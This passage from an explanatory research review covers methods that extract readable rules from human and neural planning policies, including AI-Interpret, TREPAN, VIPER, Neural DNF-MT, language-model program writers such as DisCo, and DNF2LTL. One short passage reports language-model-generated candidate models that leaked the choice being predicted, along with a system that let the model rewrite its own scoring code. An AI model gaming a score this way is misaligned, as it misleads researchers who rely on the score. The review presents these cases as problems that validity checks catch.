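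A grammar, which here means a list of replacement rules, combines these blocks into 14,206 predicates. The rules start from a general symbol and replace symbols with more specific ones until only a finished predicate remains. When several replacements are available, each has the same probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen replacements gives the predicate's prior probability.

Two constructions make the vocabulary much more expressive. "Among" selects a set of nodes and can then compare them with each other. For example, *among(not observed : parent has the highest value)* is true of a hidden node if no other hidden node has a parent with a higher visible value. A planner who follows this predicate alone keeps expanding the most promising branch, which is called best-first search. Without "among", the vocabulary could still describe a node's own value or position, but ranking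 the node against the alternatives would be much harder. "All" is true when every node on the board that meets one condition also meets another. *All(not observed : largest depth)* is true when every remaining hidden node is on the same level.

An "among" predicate counts as one predicate in a conjunction even when it contains several conditions, as in *Among(not observed AND end node)*. A limit of five predicates per conjunction therefore allows formulas that need more than five conditions in plain English. This means the researcher who writes the grammar influences which strategies look simple.

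The grammar can even determine which criterion the rule attributes to the planner. Take a planner who opens only end nodes and stops after finding +48. After each click, "the previous click revealed the highest possible value" and "stopping now would earn at least 30" are either both true or both false, because stopping at a visible +24, with the nodes on the way to it still hidden, would earn only 24 on average. Data from this planner therefore cannot distinguish the two criteria. The grammar derives both from the same symbol, but the statement about earnings also needs one of nine thresholds, so its prior probability is nine times lower. LPP will therefore select the rule about +48, even for someone who stops because 30 points are enough.

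Writing the vocabulary takes most of the human effort. Skirzyński and colleagues' whole analysis took about 20 days. They spent about two weeks studying the task and setting up the vocabulary, five days running the code, and one day examining the output. They recommend starting from strategies that people are already thought to use, breaking these into elementary conditions, and then adding predicates for any features of the task that the known strategies don't use. For choices between gambles, the predicates might pick out the most promising gamble or the least explored one. For chess, they suggest predicates for how often a player has tried a move, how far ahead the player looked, and how much the latest trial changed the player's estimate of the move.

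AI-Interpret can work with an incomplete vocabulary of predicates because it keeps the demonstrations that are easiest to describe, so it will usually find an approximate rule for some strategies. But this makes gaps hard to notice. If a predicate is missing, AI-Interpret gives no error message and returns a rule that covers only the behaviour the remaining predicates can express. One common strategy was missing from the published results because no predicate referred to the second-highest value.

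### A worked extraction

For example, an invented policy for the rising setting opens end nodes until +48 appears or none are left, and then stops. If the first click reveals +48, however, the policy opens one of the two hidden nodes on the way there before stopping. Both nodes have the same rating.

Three simulated rounds give eight clicks:

- Round 1: end node (−24), end node (+24), end node (+48), stop.
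- Round 2: end node (−48), end node (−24), end node (+48), stop.
- Round 3: end node (+48), second-level node on the way to it (−4), stop.

The four predicates are "hidden", "end node", "best value found" and "on the way", which is true of a node on the path to a visible +48. Every click that the policy does not rate highest is a negative example, and so is any click on an open node. When the policy stops, all twelve nodes become negative examples.

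| Type of node | Hidden | End node | Best value found | On the way | Clicked | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden end node, before +48 | true | true | false | false | 7 | 0 |
| Hidden inner node, before +48 | true | false | false | false | 0 | 42 |
| Hidden end node, after +48 | true | true | true | false | 0 | 16 |
| Hidden inner node on the way to +48 | true | false | true | true | 1 | 5 |
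| Other hidden inner node, after +48 | true | false | true | false | 0 | 16 |
| Open node | false | varies | varies | varies | 0 | 15 |

AI-Interpret first tries to describe all eight clicks. It fails because the vector in the fourth row was clicked once and rejected five times. No formula built from these predicates, however long, can permit the click in round 3 and forbid the five that were rejected. The tree learner follows the majority and marks the vector as forbidden. This gives the click in round 3 a probability of zero, so the whole set of demonstrations also has a probability of zero.

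The algorithm then uses its clusters of clicks. Seven clicks have identical vectors and form one cluster. The odd click differs from them in three of the four predicates and forms another.

For the cluster of seven, suppose that each predicate has a prior probability of 1/4 and that the formula has only one conjunction. Two formulas then fit. The first, *Hidden AND end node AND NOT best value found*, has a prior of (1/4)³, or 1/64. The second adds *NOT on the way*, which permits the same clicks but lowers the prior to 1/256. The demonstrations are equally probable under both formulas, so the shorter one has a posterior probability of 4/5. The value of the cluster is 0.8 × 7/8 = 0.70.

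No formula can both permit the odd click and account for the five rejections, so the cluster containing that click has a value of zero. Even with a perfect description, its value could not exceed 1/8, because it contains only one of the eight demonstrations. AI-Interpret removes the cluster and starts again.

With seven clicks left, one condition is too few. So are two: *hidden AND end node* would keep opening end nodes after +48 had appeared, when the policy had already stopped. Three conditions are enough:

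*hidden AND end node AND NOT best value found*

This is the example rule from the beginning. It earns about 39.7 points a round, while the invented policy earns about 39.4 because in a quarter of rounds it loses 1 point on an extra click that cannot change its choice of path. The return ratio is about 1.01, far above the threshold, so AI-Interpret accepts the rule. The divergence test in Human-Interpret would also accept it, since the difference of 0.25 points is less than 1% of the best policy's score.

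The return test alone would also have accepted the two-condition formula. Opening all six end nodes every time earns about 37.0 points, or 94% of what the policy earns. The tolerance would still have led to the three-condition rule, because its return ratio is about 0.07 higher and a difference of 0.025 is enough.

The exception fails to fit only because the vocabulary has a gap. With a fifth predicate, "at least two nodes are open", the following formula fits all eight clicks and all three stops:

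*(hidden AND end node AND NOT best value found) OR (hidden AND on the way AND NOT at least two nodes open)*

The full vocabulary contains a predicate that counts open nodes, so AI-Interpret could find this formula in practice. When the vocabulary lacks a necessary predicate, a researcher has to notice that it is missing and write it.

In *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (Poesia and Sampaio, 2025), language models write features as short programs, which a decision tree then combines. One of the paper's two algorithms generates new features as needed while it builds the tree. In the worked example, it could request a new feature at the fourth row, where the existing predicates cannot separate the clicks. The resulting predictors were often competitive with neural networks on chess positions, images and text.

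Features written as programs would need a strong penalty for complexity if they were used to describe human planning. A program can always pick out one odd click by an incidental detail of the board, such as the position of a −24, and the tree would then fit the data without revealing anything about how the person plans. This is less likely with predicates written before anyone has seen the clicks.

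### What it means to drop a person's exceptions

Dropping an exception often improves a rule meant for teaching. The extra click in the worked example wastes a point, so a learner is better off without it. The best policy has a procedure for rounds with no +48, but including even that would make the rule much longer for little gain.

When a rule is meant to describe a person, the same omission removes part of the finding. The extra click might be a check that the person makes when success comes suspiciously early, and an observer might learn more from that habit than from the ordinary search for +48. The acceptance test won't detect this omission, because it measures only points, and a habit can be very regular without affecting the score.

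Few of the dropped clicks are likely to be slips, because Human-Interpret has already removed most slips by restricting each policy to its top-rated actions. Every odd click in the demonstrations is therefore one that the policy rated highest, or tied for highest, on that board. In 128 simulated rounds, the invented policy would make its extra click about 32 times. Such a pattern may be a real habit of the people in the cluster, or it may be an artefact of fitting one policy to rounds that don't belong together.

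Skirzyński and colleagues explain that a demonstration may be rejected because the vocabulary cannot express it or because poor clustering of rounds grouped it with demonstrations that differ from it. AI-Interpret treats both cases alike. In their benchmark, it used only 67% of the simulated clicks to build its rules. The human clicks that correspond to the rejected simulated clicks still count towards a strategy's reported frequency, so a strategy can look more common than the behaviour its rule describes.

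Their results include a rule that probably went wrong in this way. The rule is to open all the end nodes, sibling by sibling, with no condition for stopping early. Researchers had identified a very similar strategy by hand, but that one does stop early. Skirzyński and colleagues think that AI-Interpret removed the clicks that would have revealed the stopping condition. The rule still passed the seven-run threshold. Repetition filters out accidents of a single run, but every run used the same vocabulary and the same procedure for dropping clusters, so the same error could recur.

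Silver and colleagues tested an alternative that keeps every demonstration. It assumes the player follows the formula with probability 1 − ε and otherwise acts at random, so a forbidden click is improbable instead of impossible. In their Nim demonstrations, 20% of the actions were random. With ε set to zero, LPP found no formula consistent with the demonstrations. With a large ε, it returned formulas that were too simple and treated the actions that didn't fit them as noise. A very small ε worked consistently well, though it was far below the true rate of random actions.

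Under this scheme, the rule includes an exception only if it occurs often enough. Suppose ε is 0.01 and there are 13 possible actions. A rule that omits the extra click gives it a probability of 0.01/13, or about 1 in 1,300, while a rule that includes it gives it about 1/2, which is some 650 times higher. The second conjunction needs three more predicates, and if all 14,206 predicates are equally probable, adding three divides the prior by about 2.9 trillion. Five occurrences of the exception are enough to outweigh that. The exception occurs 32 times in the invented policy, so the rule would include it, but a click that happened only once would be left out.

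A noise model also cannot express a habit that has no predicate, but it keeps the unexplained clicks in the data, where they lower the rule's score. Human-Interpret uses this kind of error rate later, when it compares finished sets of rules on the human clicks. By then, AI-Interpret has already chosen each rule from the demonstrations it kept. Researchers could partly make up for this by publishing the dropped clusters with each rule. A reader who saw 32 clicks on the way to a +48, all after a lucky first click, would know which predicate to add.

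## What other ways are there to extract rules from a neural policy?

AI-Interpret uses only a policy's outputs, meaning its clicks and its ratings of the other available clicks, so it would work the same way on a neural network. Researchers call such methods pedagogical. Decompositional methods instead derive rules from a network's weights and internal units. According to *NEUROLOGIC* (2025), a paper on extracting logic rules from deep networks, decompositional methods must find the important ranges of values in each layer and trace them back to the inputs. The search grows exponentially with the number of input features, so most of these methods work only on very small networks.

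### TREPAN

TREPAN, a pedagogical method from the 1990s, builds a decision tree by querying a network. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, call the network an oracle because the algorithm can give it any input and get a classification. Ordinary tree learners run short of data near the bottom of the tree, since every split divides the examples between branches. TREPAN generates new examples that satisfy all the conditions on the path to a branch and labels them with the network's classifications. In the experiments, it considered at least 1,000 examples for every split.

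The algorithm always extends the branch with the largest value of

reach × (1 − fidelity),

where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the branch and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree agrees with the network. A branch that receives half the inputs and gets 10% of them wrong (0.05) therefore comes before one that receives 4% and gets them all wrong (0.04).

A split in TREPAN can also require at least *m* of *n* conditions. "At least two of A, B and C" is easy to read, but in disjunctive normal form (DNF) it becomes *(A AND B) OR (A AND C) OR (B AND C)*. "At least five of ten" would need 252 alternatives. An algorithm that can only write DNF may therefore need a very complicated formula for a criterion that is simple for a person to apply.

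On one test problem, recognising protein-coding stretches of DNA, a standard tree learner needed 155 internal nodes to classify 90.3% of test cases correctly. TREPAN's trees had 10 internal nodes, with 36 conditions in total, and classified 91.4% correctly, compared with 94.1% for the networks. On all four problems, the trees TREPAN extracted from networks were more accurate than those the standard learner built directly from the data, and TREPAN's trees agreed with their networks on 86% to 96% of test cases. Fitting a flexible model first can therefore help even when the goal is a simple model.

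TREPAN draws each feature's value separately, so it can generate impossible combinations. On the planning tree, it could generate a case in which "all end nodes are open" is true but the end node under consideration is hidden. The network would still classify this case, and TREPAN would use that label to build its decision tree.

Agreement on sampled inputs also doesn't guarantee agreement on the rest. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) treats a rule as a statement such as "if +48 is visible, the network stops", which is false if even one input violates it. The paper shows that checking rules is co-NP-hard when the conditions combine linear inequalities, so unless P = NP, no algorithm can do it quickly for every network. The twelve-node tree is small enough that a computer could test all 244 million boards.

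### VIPER

A policy's actions determine which states it reaches next, which makes policies harder to imitate than classifiers. If a student tree learns only from the teacher's rounds, one mistake can lead it to a state the teacher never visited, where it has no examples. The DAGGER algorithm solves this by letting the student act and labelling every state it reaches with the action the teacher would have taken there. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) extended DAGGER into VIPER. Much later work on distilling policies into trees builds on VIPER or compares itself with it.

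VIPER repeats four steps:

1. Run the current tree on the task and record the states it reaches. (In the first repetition, the teacher acts.)
2. Label each state with the teacher's action and add it to the data.
3. Draw a training set from all the data so far, sampling each state in proportion to its weight.
4. Train a new decision tree on that set.

At the end it keeps the tree that does best in validation. The weight of a state *s* is

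ℓ(*s*) = V(*s*) − min Q(*s*, *a*),

where Q(*s*, *a*) is the expected reward if the teacher takes action *a* and then continues as usual, V(*s*) is the expected reward if the teacher chooses the action too, and the minimum runs over all actions. The weight is therefore the cost of the worst possible mistake in that state.

Bastani and colleagues construct a small problem to show why counting a policy's disagreements with the teacher is not enough to judge it. One policy differs from the teacher in a single state and earns nothing, while another differs in almost every state and earns nearly the full reward. The second is clearly the better controller, but the first is arguably the better description of how the teacher acts.

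The same conflict arises on the planning tree. Suppose the teacher is the best policy for the rising setting. At the start of a round, its expected score is about 40 points, and the worst mistake, stopping at once, earns 0, so the weight is about 40. Once +48 is visible, the worst mistake is a useless click, which loses 1 point, so the weight is 1. VIPER would therefore sample an opening board about 40 times as often as a board that shows +48. This weighting makes sense for earning points, since a planner who always opens all six end nodes loses less than 3 points a round. But the stopping condition may be what an observer wants to know about a person, and the decision tree would be trained on few examples of it.

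When a teacher provides only the probability of each action, Bastani and colleagues replace Q(*s*, *a*) with the logarithm of that probability. For a softmax policy, the weight becomes the difference between the highest and lowest action scores on the board. With a policy fitted to people, this version would favour boards where the policy strongly prefers some clicks to others, regardless of how many points were at stake.

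In the video game Pong, a VIPER tree with 769 nodes matched the teacher's perfect score of 21, using the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as inputs. DAGGER needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. To score 20, VIPER needed only 127 nodes, about a sixth as many as it needed for 21.

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees that a computer can verify, and a tree with several hundred nodes is still small enough for that. They extracted a 31-node tree for a simplified version of Pong, and it played perfectly in tests. A solver then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle oscillated and could miss the ball. They added one node to the top of the tree to correct the action in that region, and the solver proved that the repaired tree never loses, though such a proof does not cover the network the tree came from.

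A tree can also match the score of the network it imitates while behaving quite differently. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (Al-Tamari and Kadour, 2026), a master's seminar project, distilled a network that balances a pole on a cart into a tree at most seven levels deep. The tree kept the pole up in all 50 test runs, but it switched rapidly between pushing one way and the other, whereas the network varied its force smoothly. Keeping the tree shallow also required adding a feature that combines the pole's angle with its speed, because an ordinary tree tests one feature at a time.

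### Pruning a distilled tree

Distilled trees are often too large to read, so researchers also try to shrink them. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) starts with trees of up to 1,024 leaves, the end points that specify an action. The most successful of its three methods counts how often the policy passes through each node, removes a batch of the least used nodes, and runs the smaller tree to measure its score. If the score falls too far, the method restores the batch and tries removing each half separately.

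"Too far" depends mainly on the score after the previous step. With a limit of 5% and an original score of 100, the first pruned tree has to score at least 95. If it scores exactly 95, the next one has to score only 90, and so on down to a fixed floor. Small losses can therefore add up. Ringer and Tokic report these scores for landing a simulated spacecraft, a task in which the original network averaged 262:

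| Leaves | Average score |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 |
| 126 | 163.5 |
| 121 | 136.8 |
| 33 | 194.1 |
| 32 | 206.4 |
| 31 | 168.2 |

The 32-leaf tree keeps 87% of the full tree's score with 3% of its leaves. It also scores higher than trees about four times its size, so someone who stopped pruning at the first sharp drop in score would have missed it. Scores varied widely between landings, with standard deviations from 91 to 158, so some of the difference between neighbouring sizes may be chance.

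In CartPole, another pole-balancing task, the last pruning step cut the tree from eight leaves to six without lowering the score. Bastani and colleagues had managed a similar task with a two-leaf tree. In harder tasks, the main drop in score came before any pruning. On a simulated two-legged walker, the distilled tree averaged 1,815 points, compared with 3,917 for the network.

Ringer and Tokic used the number of leaves as a stand-in for readability but did not test whether people understand the smaller trees better. They acknowledge that a larger tree with clear conditions may be easier to read than a smaller one with obscure conditions.

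This kind of pruning has the same weakness as AI-Interpret's acceptance test when the goal is to describe people. Pruning by use and score would remove the extra click in the worked extraction because that click is rare and loses a point.

### Networks built from logic

Another option is to train a network whose parts already correspond to AND and OR. Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025), in *Neural DNF-MT*, use inputs that range from −1 (false) to 1 (true). Each node computes

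*y* = tanh(Σ *wᵢxᵢ* + *β*), with *β* = *δ*(max |*wᵢ*| − Σ |*wᵢ*|),

where the *xᵢ* are the inputs, the *wᵢ* are the weights, and tanh compresses any number into the range from −1 to 1. The node approximates AND if *δ* is 1 and OR if *δ* is −1.

For the rule *hidden AND end node AND NOT best value found*, the weights could be 6, 6 and −6. With *δ* = 1, *β* is 6 − 18 = −12. If all three conditions hold, the sum is 18 − 12 = 6, and tanh(6) is almost exactly 1. If one condition fails, the sum is 6 − 12 = −6, and the output is almost exactly −1. With *δ* = −1, *β* is +12, and the output is close to −1 only if all three conditions fail.

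A layer of AND nodes feeds a layer of OR nodes, one for each action, so the network has the shape of a DNF formula. The weights can take any value during training. *δ* grows gradually from 0.1 to 1, making the logic stricter, because the network may learn nothing if the logic is strict from the start. To turn the trained network into a formula, Baugh and colleagues delete connections that don't affect its behaviour and round every remaining weight to 6, 0 or −6. An input with a weight of 6 becomes a condition, one with −6 becomes a negated condition, and one with 0 drops out.

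Rounding can change the policy. In one failed run, the OR node for an action had weights of 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33. The third input normally decided the outcome, but after rounding all three counted equally. On one board, the input with the smallest original weight alone then triggered the action, and the formula permitted two actions at once where the task requires exactly one. For policies that choose at random between actions, Baugh and colleagues leave the OR layer unrounded and attach probabilities to the rules.

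The rules can also be translated back into network weights, so people can edit these policies. In one task, an agent has to open three doors along a corridor and walk onto a goal square. Baugh and colleagues extracted a short set of rules, then changed the task so that the agent had to stand in front of the goal square and operate it. An ordinary network trained on the original task failed the new one. The researchers rewrote the extracted rules by hand and converted them back into weights of 6, 0 and −6. The resulting network solved the new task in the fewest possible steps without further training.

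Some extracted rules are easy to read. For a corridor where one square reverses the controls, the whole policy is "go left on square 1, otherwise go right". The program extracted for the card game blackjack is much harder to read. It defines 37 combinations of cards, then gives 201 statements of the probability of taking another card. Each statement lists which of the 37 combinations are present and which are absent, which makes more than 7,000 conditions in total. The program also wins fewer games than the network, 40.8% compared with 42.2%.

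In a task where a taxi collects a passenger, the input is a single number that encodes the taxi's position, the passenger's position and the destination. One extracted condition excludes more than a hundred of these numbers, in the form "not state 14, not state 21, not state 28". The condition is a valid logical formula, but no reader could learn from it how the taxi drives. Predicates such as "the passenger is in the taxi" would have helped, but the network had none. AI-Interpret avoids this problem because its predicates have meanings before the search begins and its conjunctions have a maximum length, but the predicates take two weeks of human work.

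### Programs written by language models

Language models can do some of that work. Poesia and Sampaio use them to write predicates for a decision tree, and other researchers use them to write a complete program that imitates a person. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) describes a trade-off between using language models and deriving equations from networks trained on behaviour. A language model can propose almost any mechanism, but its proposals reflect biases in its training data. Methods that derive equations depend more on the behavioural data, but they can express fewer kinds of mechanism.

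In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) give a language model a short record of someone's actions and have it write many short Python programs that could have produced those actions. Their method, ROTE, then computes the posterior probability of each program. It allows for an error rate ε, as Human-Interpret does when it scores finished rules. ROTE predicts the next action from the most probable programs, weighting each by its probability.

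To test ROTE on people, Jha and colleagues had ten participants act out ten scripts, such as patrolling clockwise, in a grid world. Another 25 people watched 20 steps of a participant's behaviour and predicted the next five. ROTE predicted about as accurately as these observers. It did better on repetitive scripts like "move up if possible, otherwise down", and worse on patrolling and on moving all the pink blocks to a corner. Because the participants were following scripts, short programs should describe their behaviour unusually well, and people who plan for themselves may be less regular.

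A program can also predict accurately by using information it should not have, such as the choice it is supposed to predict. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, built a system called DisCo. In each run, it generates 200 candidate models of people's choices and keeps improving the best ones. Before scoring a model, DisCo checks that the model gives the same output every time, has no access to the choice it is predicting, and does not use later trials. To check for use of later trials, DisCo corrupts the data from those trials and confirms that the prediction stays the same.

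DisCo estimates each participant's parameters from the first half of the trials and scores the model on the second half by BIC (lower is better). It also looks for parameters that nearly duplicate each other or hardly vary between people, and has the language model remove them. The final score comes from participants left out of the search.

On a task with two linked choices per trial, DisCo started from a standard model and reached an average BIC of 221. Without the checks and the removal of parameters, the average fell to 158. A lower BIC is better, but 17.8% of the accepted candidates in those runs gave inconsistent outputs, and 2.5% used the choice they were meant to predict. GeCCo, an earlier system, let the language model rewrite the code that calculates the score, and only three of its five final models for each task passed Kwon and colleagues' checks.

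A valid program can suggest a mechanism that researchers had not considered. In a task where the best of three options changes every 15 trials, the standard model assumes that people learn at different rates from good and bad results. DisCo's model instead has a single learning rate, and the values of unchosen options fade over time. It implies that the longer people go without choosing an option, the slower they will be to return to it, which experimenters can test.

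*Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) automates this next step. Language-model agents defend competing theories written as programs, design experiments for which the theories make different predictions, run them on people and write a new theory from the results. The system found that people become less sensitive to differences in a cue as its value rises, and a preregistered study with new participants confirmed the prediction. The new study is a harder test than predicting held-out trials, because nobody had its data when the system proposed the theory.

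A much weaker test is whether a program's output matches a person's answer. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) edits programs that solve grid puzzles correctly to find ones that reproduce people's wrong answers. Filtering 93,855 samples with this test left 8,246 distinct programs that reproduced human errors. Several different edits can produce the same wrong grid, so reproducing an error does not establish how the person made it.

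Even when a program predicts a player's moves well, other explanations of those moves remain possible. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) evolves programs that imitate players of repeated rock-paper-scissors, and treats these programs as hypotheses about how a player decides rather than established accounts. For interpretation, it uses the simplest program that fits well instead of the one that fits best.

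### What the methods need and what they return

| Method | Needs | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Interpret | a policy, a simulator and hand-written predicates | one short DNF formula |
| TREPAN | a network that can classify any input | a decision tree with "at least *m* of *n*" conditions |
| VIPER | a policy, a simulator, and the value or probability of each action | a decision tree, often with hundreds of nodes |
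| Ringer and Tokic's pruning | a decision tree and a simulator with rewards | a series of smaller trees, each with its score |
| Neural DNF-MT | true-or-false inputs, and a simulator or a network to imitate | logical rules, some of them editable |
| ROTE | a short record of actions and a language model | several programs with probabilities |
| DisCo | many people's choices, a starting model and a language model | one program, with parameters for each person |

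ROTE and DisCo learn directly from recorded choices. Neural DNF-MT can either learn a task by trial and error or imitate an existing network. The other methods in the table start from a policy or network, or from a tree already distilled from one. To describe a person with VIPER, for example, a researcher would first have to fit a policy to the person's decisions and then use it as the teacher. The practical advantage is that the algorithm can query the policy as often as needed, while a participant in the planning experiment completes only 30 rounds.

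But extra queries add no information about the person. For example, a board could have all six end nodes open and showing −48. The computer deals six such end nodes in one round out of 4,096, so this should happen about once in the experiment's 5,400 rounds, and the participant would see that board only if they opened every end node. The fitted policy still assigns a probability to each possible action on it, but those probabilities are extrapolated using weights fitted to people's behaviour on other boards.

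VIPER makes such boards more common in the training data, because the student's mistakes lead it to boards the participants never reached. The teacher's answers there are useful corrections if it is a good controller, but a teacher fitted to people may be wrong about what they would do, and a tree that reproduces its answers perfectly will be wrong in the same way. A researcher could mark the branches that aren't based on any human decisions, or invite the participants back and show them those boards.

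## How is a formula turned into instructions that people can follow?

A DNF formula is used to test one possible click at a time. A computer can quickly check all twelve nodes this way, but a person wants to know what to do next. Researchers first converted the formulas into flowcharts and later into numbered steps, and each conversion can change the rule slightly.

### One rule in three forms

As a formula, the example rule for the rising setting is:

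*not observed AND end node AND NOT best value found*

As a flowchart, it is a series of questions about one node:

1. Is the node still hidden? If not, don't click it.
2. Is it an end node? If not, don't click it.
3. Was the previously observed value a 48? If so, don't click it. Otherwise, click it.

As a procedure, it is a single step: click hidden end nodes until a 48 appears.

Becker and colleagues call the flowchart a static description and the last version a procedural one. With a static description, the planner has to think of a click and then test it, and can stop only after establishing that every remaining node would fail. The order of the questions never changes the verdict, but it can greatly change the amount of work. Suppose three end nodes are open and the third shows +48. Testing the nine hidden nodes in the order above takes 21 answers (two for each of the six inner nodes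 and three for each of the three end nodes). If the question about the 48 came first, one answer would be enough, because it is the same for every node.

### Making the flowcharts

AI-Interpret produced up to four candidate trees for each reward setting, one for each promising way of clustering the clicks. Skirzyński and colleagues chose the tree with the fewest nodes and rewrote its predicates by hand as questions. The predicate "is previous observed max" became "Was the previously observed value a 48?" They used sentence patterns for "among" predicates, which produced questions like "Is it on the highest level among unobserved nodes?" In pilot experiments, they asked participants which wordings they preferred and used their comments to revise the charts.

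Small differences between predicates are easy to miss when they are rewritten as ordinary questions. Suppose a planner finds +48, then accidentally clicks another end node and reveals −24. "Best value found" is still true, so the formula above allows no more clicks. But the previously observed value is now −24, so a planner following the flowchart would go back to opening end nodes. The two versions differ only after a mistake like this, and a perfect planner never makes one in simulated rounds.

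The flowchart for the constant setting is harder to use. The planner opens first- and second-level nodes on the most promising path until one shows +10, then opens the two end nodes above it. If the best path now runs through the +10, the planner stops. Otherwise, they go back to the lower levels. The chart doesn't number these stages, so the planner has to work out the current stage from the board.

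### Comparing flowcharts with step-by-step instructions

Becker and colleagues used this strategy to test whether written steps are easier to follow than a flowchart. In their Experiment 1, 21 people recruited online received the flowchart and 21 received the written steps. The researchers hid the planning task behind a cover story about a pass-code for entering another planet. Participants could not choose a path or collect rewards, so they had no reason to try a strategy of their own. Colours on the nodes replaced the predicates. The written steps were to click nodes with green and orange until a +10 appeared, and then to click nodes with blue and pink.

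After one practice round, everyone played ten test rounds. They started with a $2 bonus and lost 20 cents for each round with a wrong click or an early stop. The main measure was click agreement, the share of a person's clicks that were consistent with the strategy. Missing clicks counted as inconsistent. The researchers also calculated the score that the same clicks would have earned in the original planning task.

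| Measure | Flowchart | Written steps | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean click agreement | 68.8% | 85.2% | .018 |
| Median click agreement | 59.8% | 92.0% | – |
| Mean time to decide | 31.6 seconds | 21.0 seconds | .002 |
| Mean expected score | 5.5 | 6.6 | .09 |

People clicked more accurately and faster with the written steps than with the flowchart, but the difference in score could be due to chance. Agreement rose by about 1.3 percentage points a round with the written steps and stayed about the same with the flowchart. The groups did not differ significantly at the start, so part of the advantage seems to have come from practice.

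The researchers wrote the steps themselves, so the experiment compared a good human summary with a flowchart derived from an algorithm's output. The summary also omits the step of returning to the lower levels when the best path does not run through the +10. People who stopped too early because of this would tend to have lower agreement, so the omission is unlikely to explain the higher accuracy, but it could explain some of the time saved. The colours also meant that nobody had to work out which path was most promising. The result comes from 42 people and one strategy. It is a reason to prefer procedures, but it does not show that an algorithm can write them as well as the researchers did.

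### A logic with an order

Becker and colleagues wrote an algorithm called DNF2LTL to generate procedures automatically. It outputs a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL). Unlike an ordinary formula, an LTL formula is true or false of a whole series of situations, here the boards and clicks of one round. The algorithm needs three standard operators, NEXT, UNTIL and UNLESS, and two that Becker and colleagues added, HOLD and LOOP.

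| Operator | Use in a procedure | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| *A* NEXT *B* | do *A*, then go on to *B* | a new numbered step |
| *A* UNTIL *B* | keep doing *A* until *B* becomes true | "Repeat this step until …" |
| *A* UNLESS *B* | do *A*, but stop before it if *B* is true | "Unless …, in which case stop at the previous step" |
| HOLD *A* | do *A* at least once, until it no longer applies | "Repeat this step as long as possible" |
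| LOOP | return to an earlier step | "GOTO step 1" |

### How DNF2LTL finds the steps

A DNF formula lists its alternatives in no particular order, so DNF2LTL looks for the order in the demonstrations. An earlier example was a planner who opens the three first-level nodes and then clicks in no recognisable order:

*(not observed AND first-level node AND NOT all first-level nodes observed) OR (not observed AND all first-level nodes observed)*

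The algorithm handles it like this:

1. It splits the formula into its two alternatives and deletes any predicates on a list of unwanted ones.
2. It checks which alternative is true at each click. In every round, the first is true for three clicks and then gives way to the second, so the first becomes step 1 and the second becomes step 2. If an earlier alternative became true again later, the algorithm would add a LOOP.
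3. It looks for a condition that is false throughout step 1 and true when step 2 begins. "All first-level nodes are open" qualifies, so it becomes the UNTIL condition. If several conditions qualify, the algorithm picks the one that makes the demonstrations most probable, and if none does, it uses HOLD. When some rounds end before the last step, it also looks for an UNLESS condition to account for the early stop.
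4. If different rounds follow different sequences of steps, it builds a procedure for each sequence.

At the end, the algorithm returns only the procedure that makes the demonstrations most probable. If people in a cluster sometimes worked in one order and sometimes in another, it can leave out the less probable version.

In their paper on human strategies, Skirzyński and colleagues translate the formula for this planner into a two-step procedure. The first step is to click the first-level nodes until all are open. The second is to stop, or to click some random nodes and then stop. This differs slightly from the formula, under which the planner opens all twelve nodes, because the procedure allows the planner to stop after three. The procedure probably describes someone who clicks without a pattern better than the formula does, but the conversion introduced the option to stop early.

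### Where "until a 48 appears" comes from

The example rule has only one alternative, so there is no order to find, but DNF2LTL still has to turn "NOT best value found" into a stopping point. With Human-Interpret's settings, it deletes the condition rather than moving it behind an UNTIL, then searches the demonstrations for a new condition. Every predicate that may serve as an UNTIL condition is also on the list of unwanted predicates, so only *not observed AND end node* remains after the first step.

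Two kinds of rounds determine what the search finds. In one, the planner finds a 48 and stops. "The previous value was 48" is false until then and true at the stop. In the other, the planner opens all six end nodes without finding a 48. That condition never becomes true, but "all end nodes are open" does. Neither condition fits both rounds. The algorithm can also try pairs joined by OR, and this pair fits both:

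*(not observed AND end node) UNTIL (all end nodes are open OR the previous value was 48)*

This is the formula Human-Interpret found for one of the common human strategies. The example rule did not include the condition about all end nodes, but adding it changes nothing because the rule already stops there.

The new search can also change the formula's meaning. DNF2LTL may replace AI-Interpret's stopping condition with a different one that happens to become true at the same moments. In the published run, the algorithm could accept a condition that was incompatible with the candidates from up to half of the demonstrations. A reader who wants to know when a person stops should therefore compare the final instruction with the original formula.

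### Pruning the conditions

The procedure may still contain unnecessary conditions. DNF2LTL goes through them one at a time and deletes a condition if the recorded clicks become more probable without it. In Human-Interpret, the recorded clicks are people's own, according to Skirzyński and colleagues.

For example, a procedure might be to open an end node and then its sibling, the other end node on the same branch. After the first click, the sibling condition permits only one of the five hidden end nodes. If the calculation allows for a 10% error rate, a click on the sibling has a probability of 0.9 with the condition, and a click on any other end node has a probability of about 0.009. Without the condition, each of the five has a probability of 0.18. If all the second clicks are on end nodes, the condition stays in the procedure as long as at least 65% of them are on the sibling. People could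 therefore ignore the condition a third of the time and it would still appear in the instructions as a fixed part of the strategy, because the procedure can't express that people only usually follow a step.

Pruning may also leave unnecessary conditions in place. Under the published criterion, it deletes a condition only if doing so makes the recorded clicks more probable, so it keeps conditions that never affect which clicks are permitted.

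### Translating with a fixed dictionary

Human-Interpret then replaces each predicate and operator with a phrase from a dictionary that the researchers wrote in advance. In Skirzyński and colleagues' example, DNF2LTL changes "unobserved, end node, best value not yet seen" to *unobserved AND end node UNTIL best value seen*. The dictionary turns the part before UNTIL into an instruction to click on nodes that are "unobserved leaves", and the rest into "Repeat this step until the previously observed node uncovers a 48."

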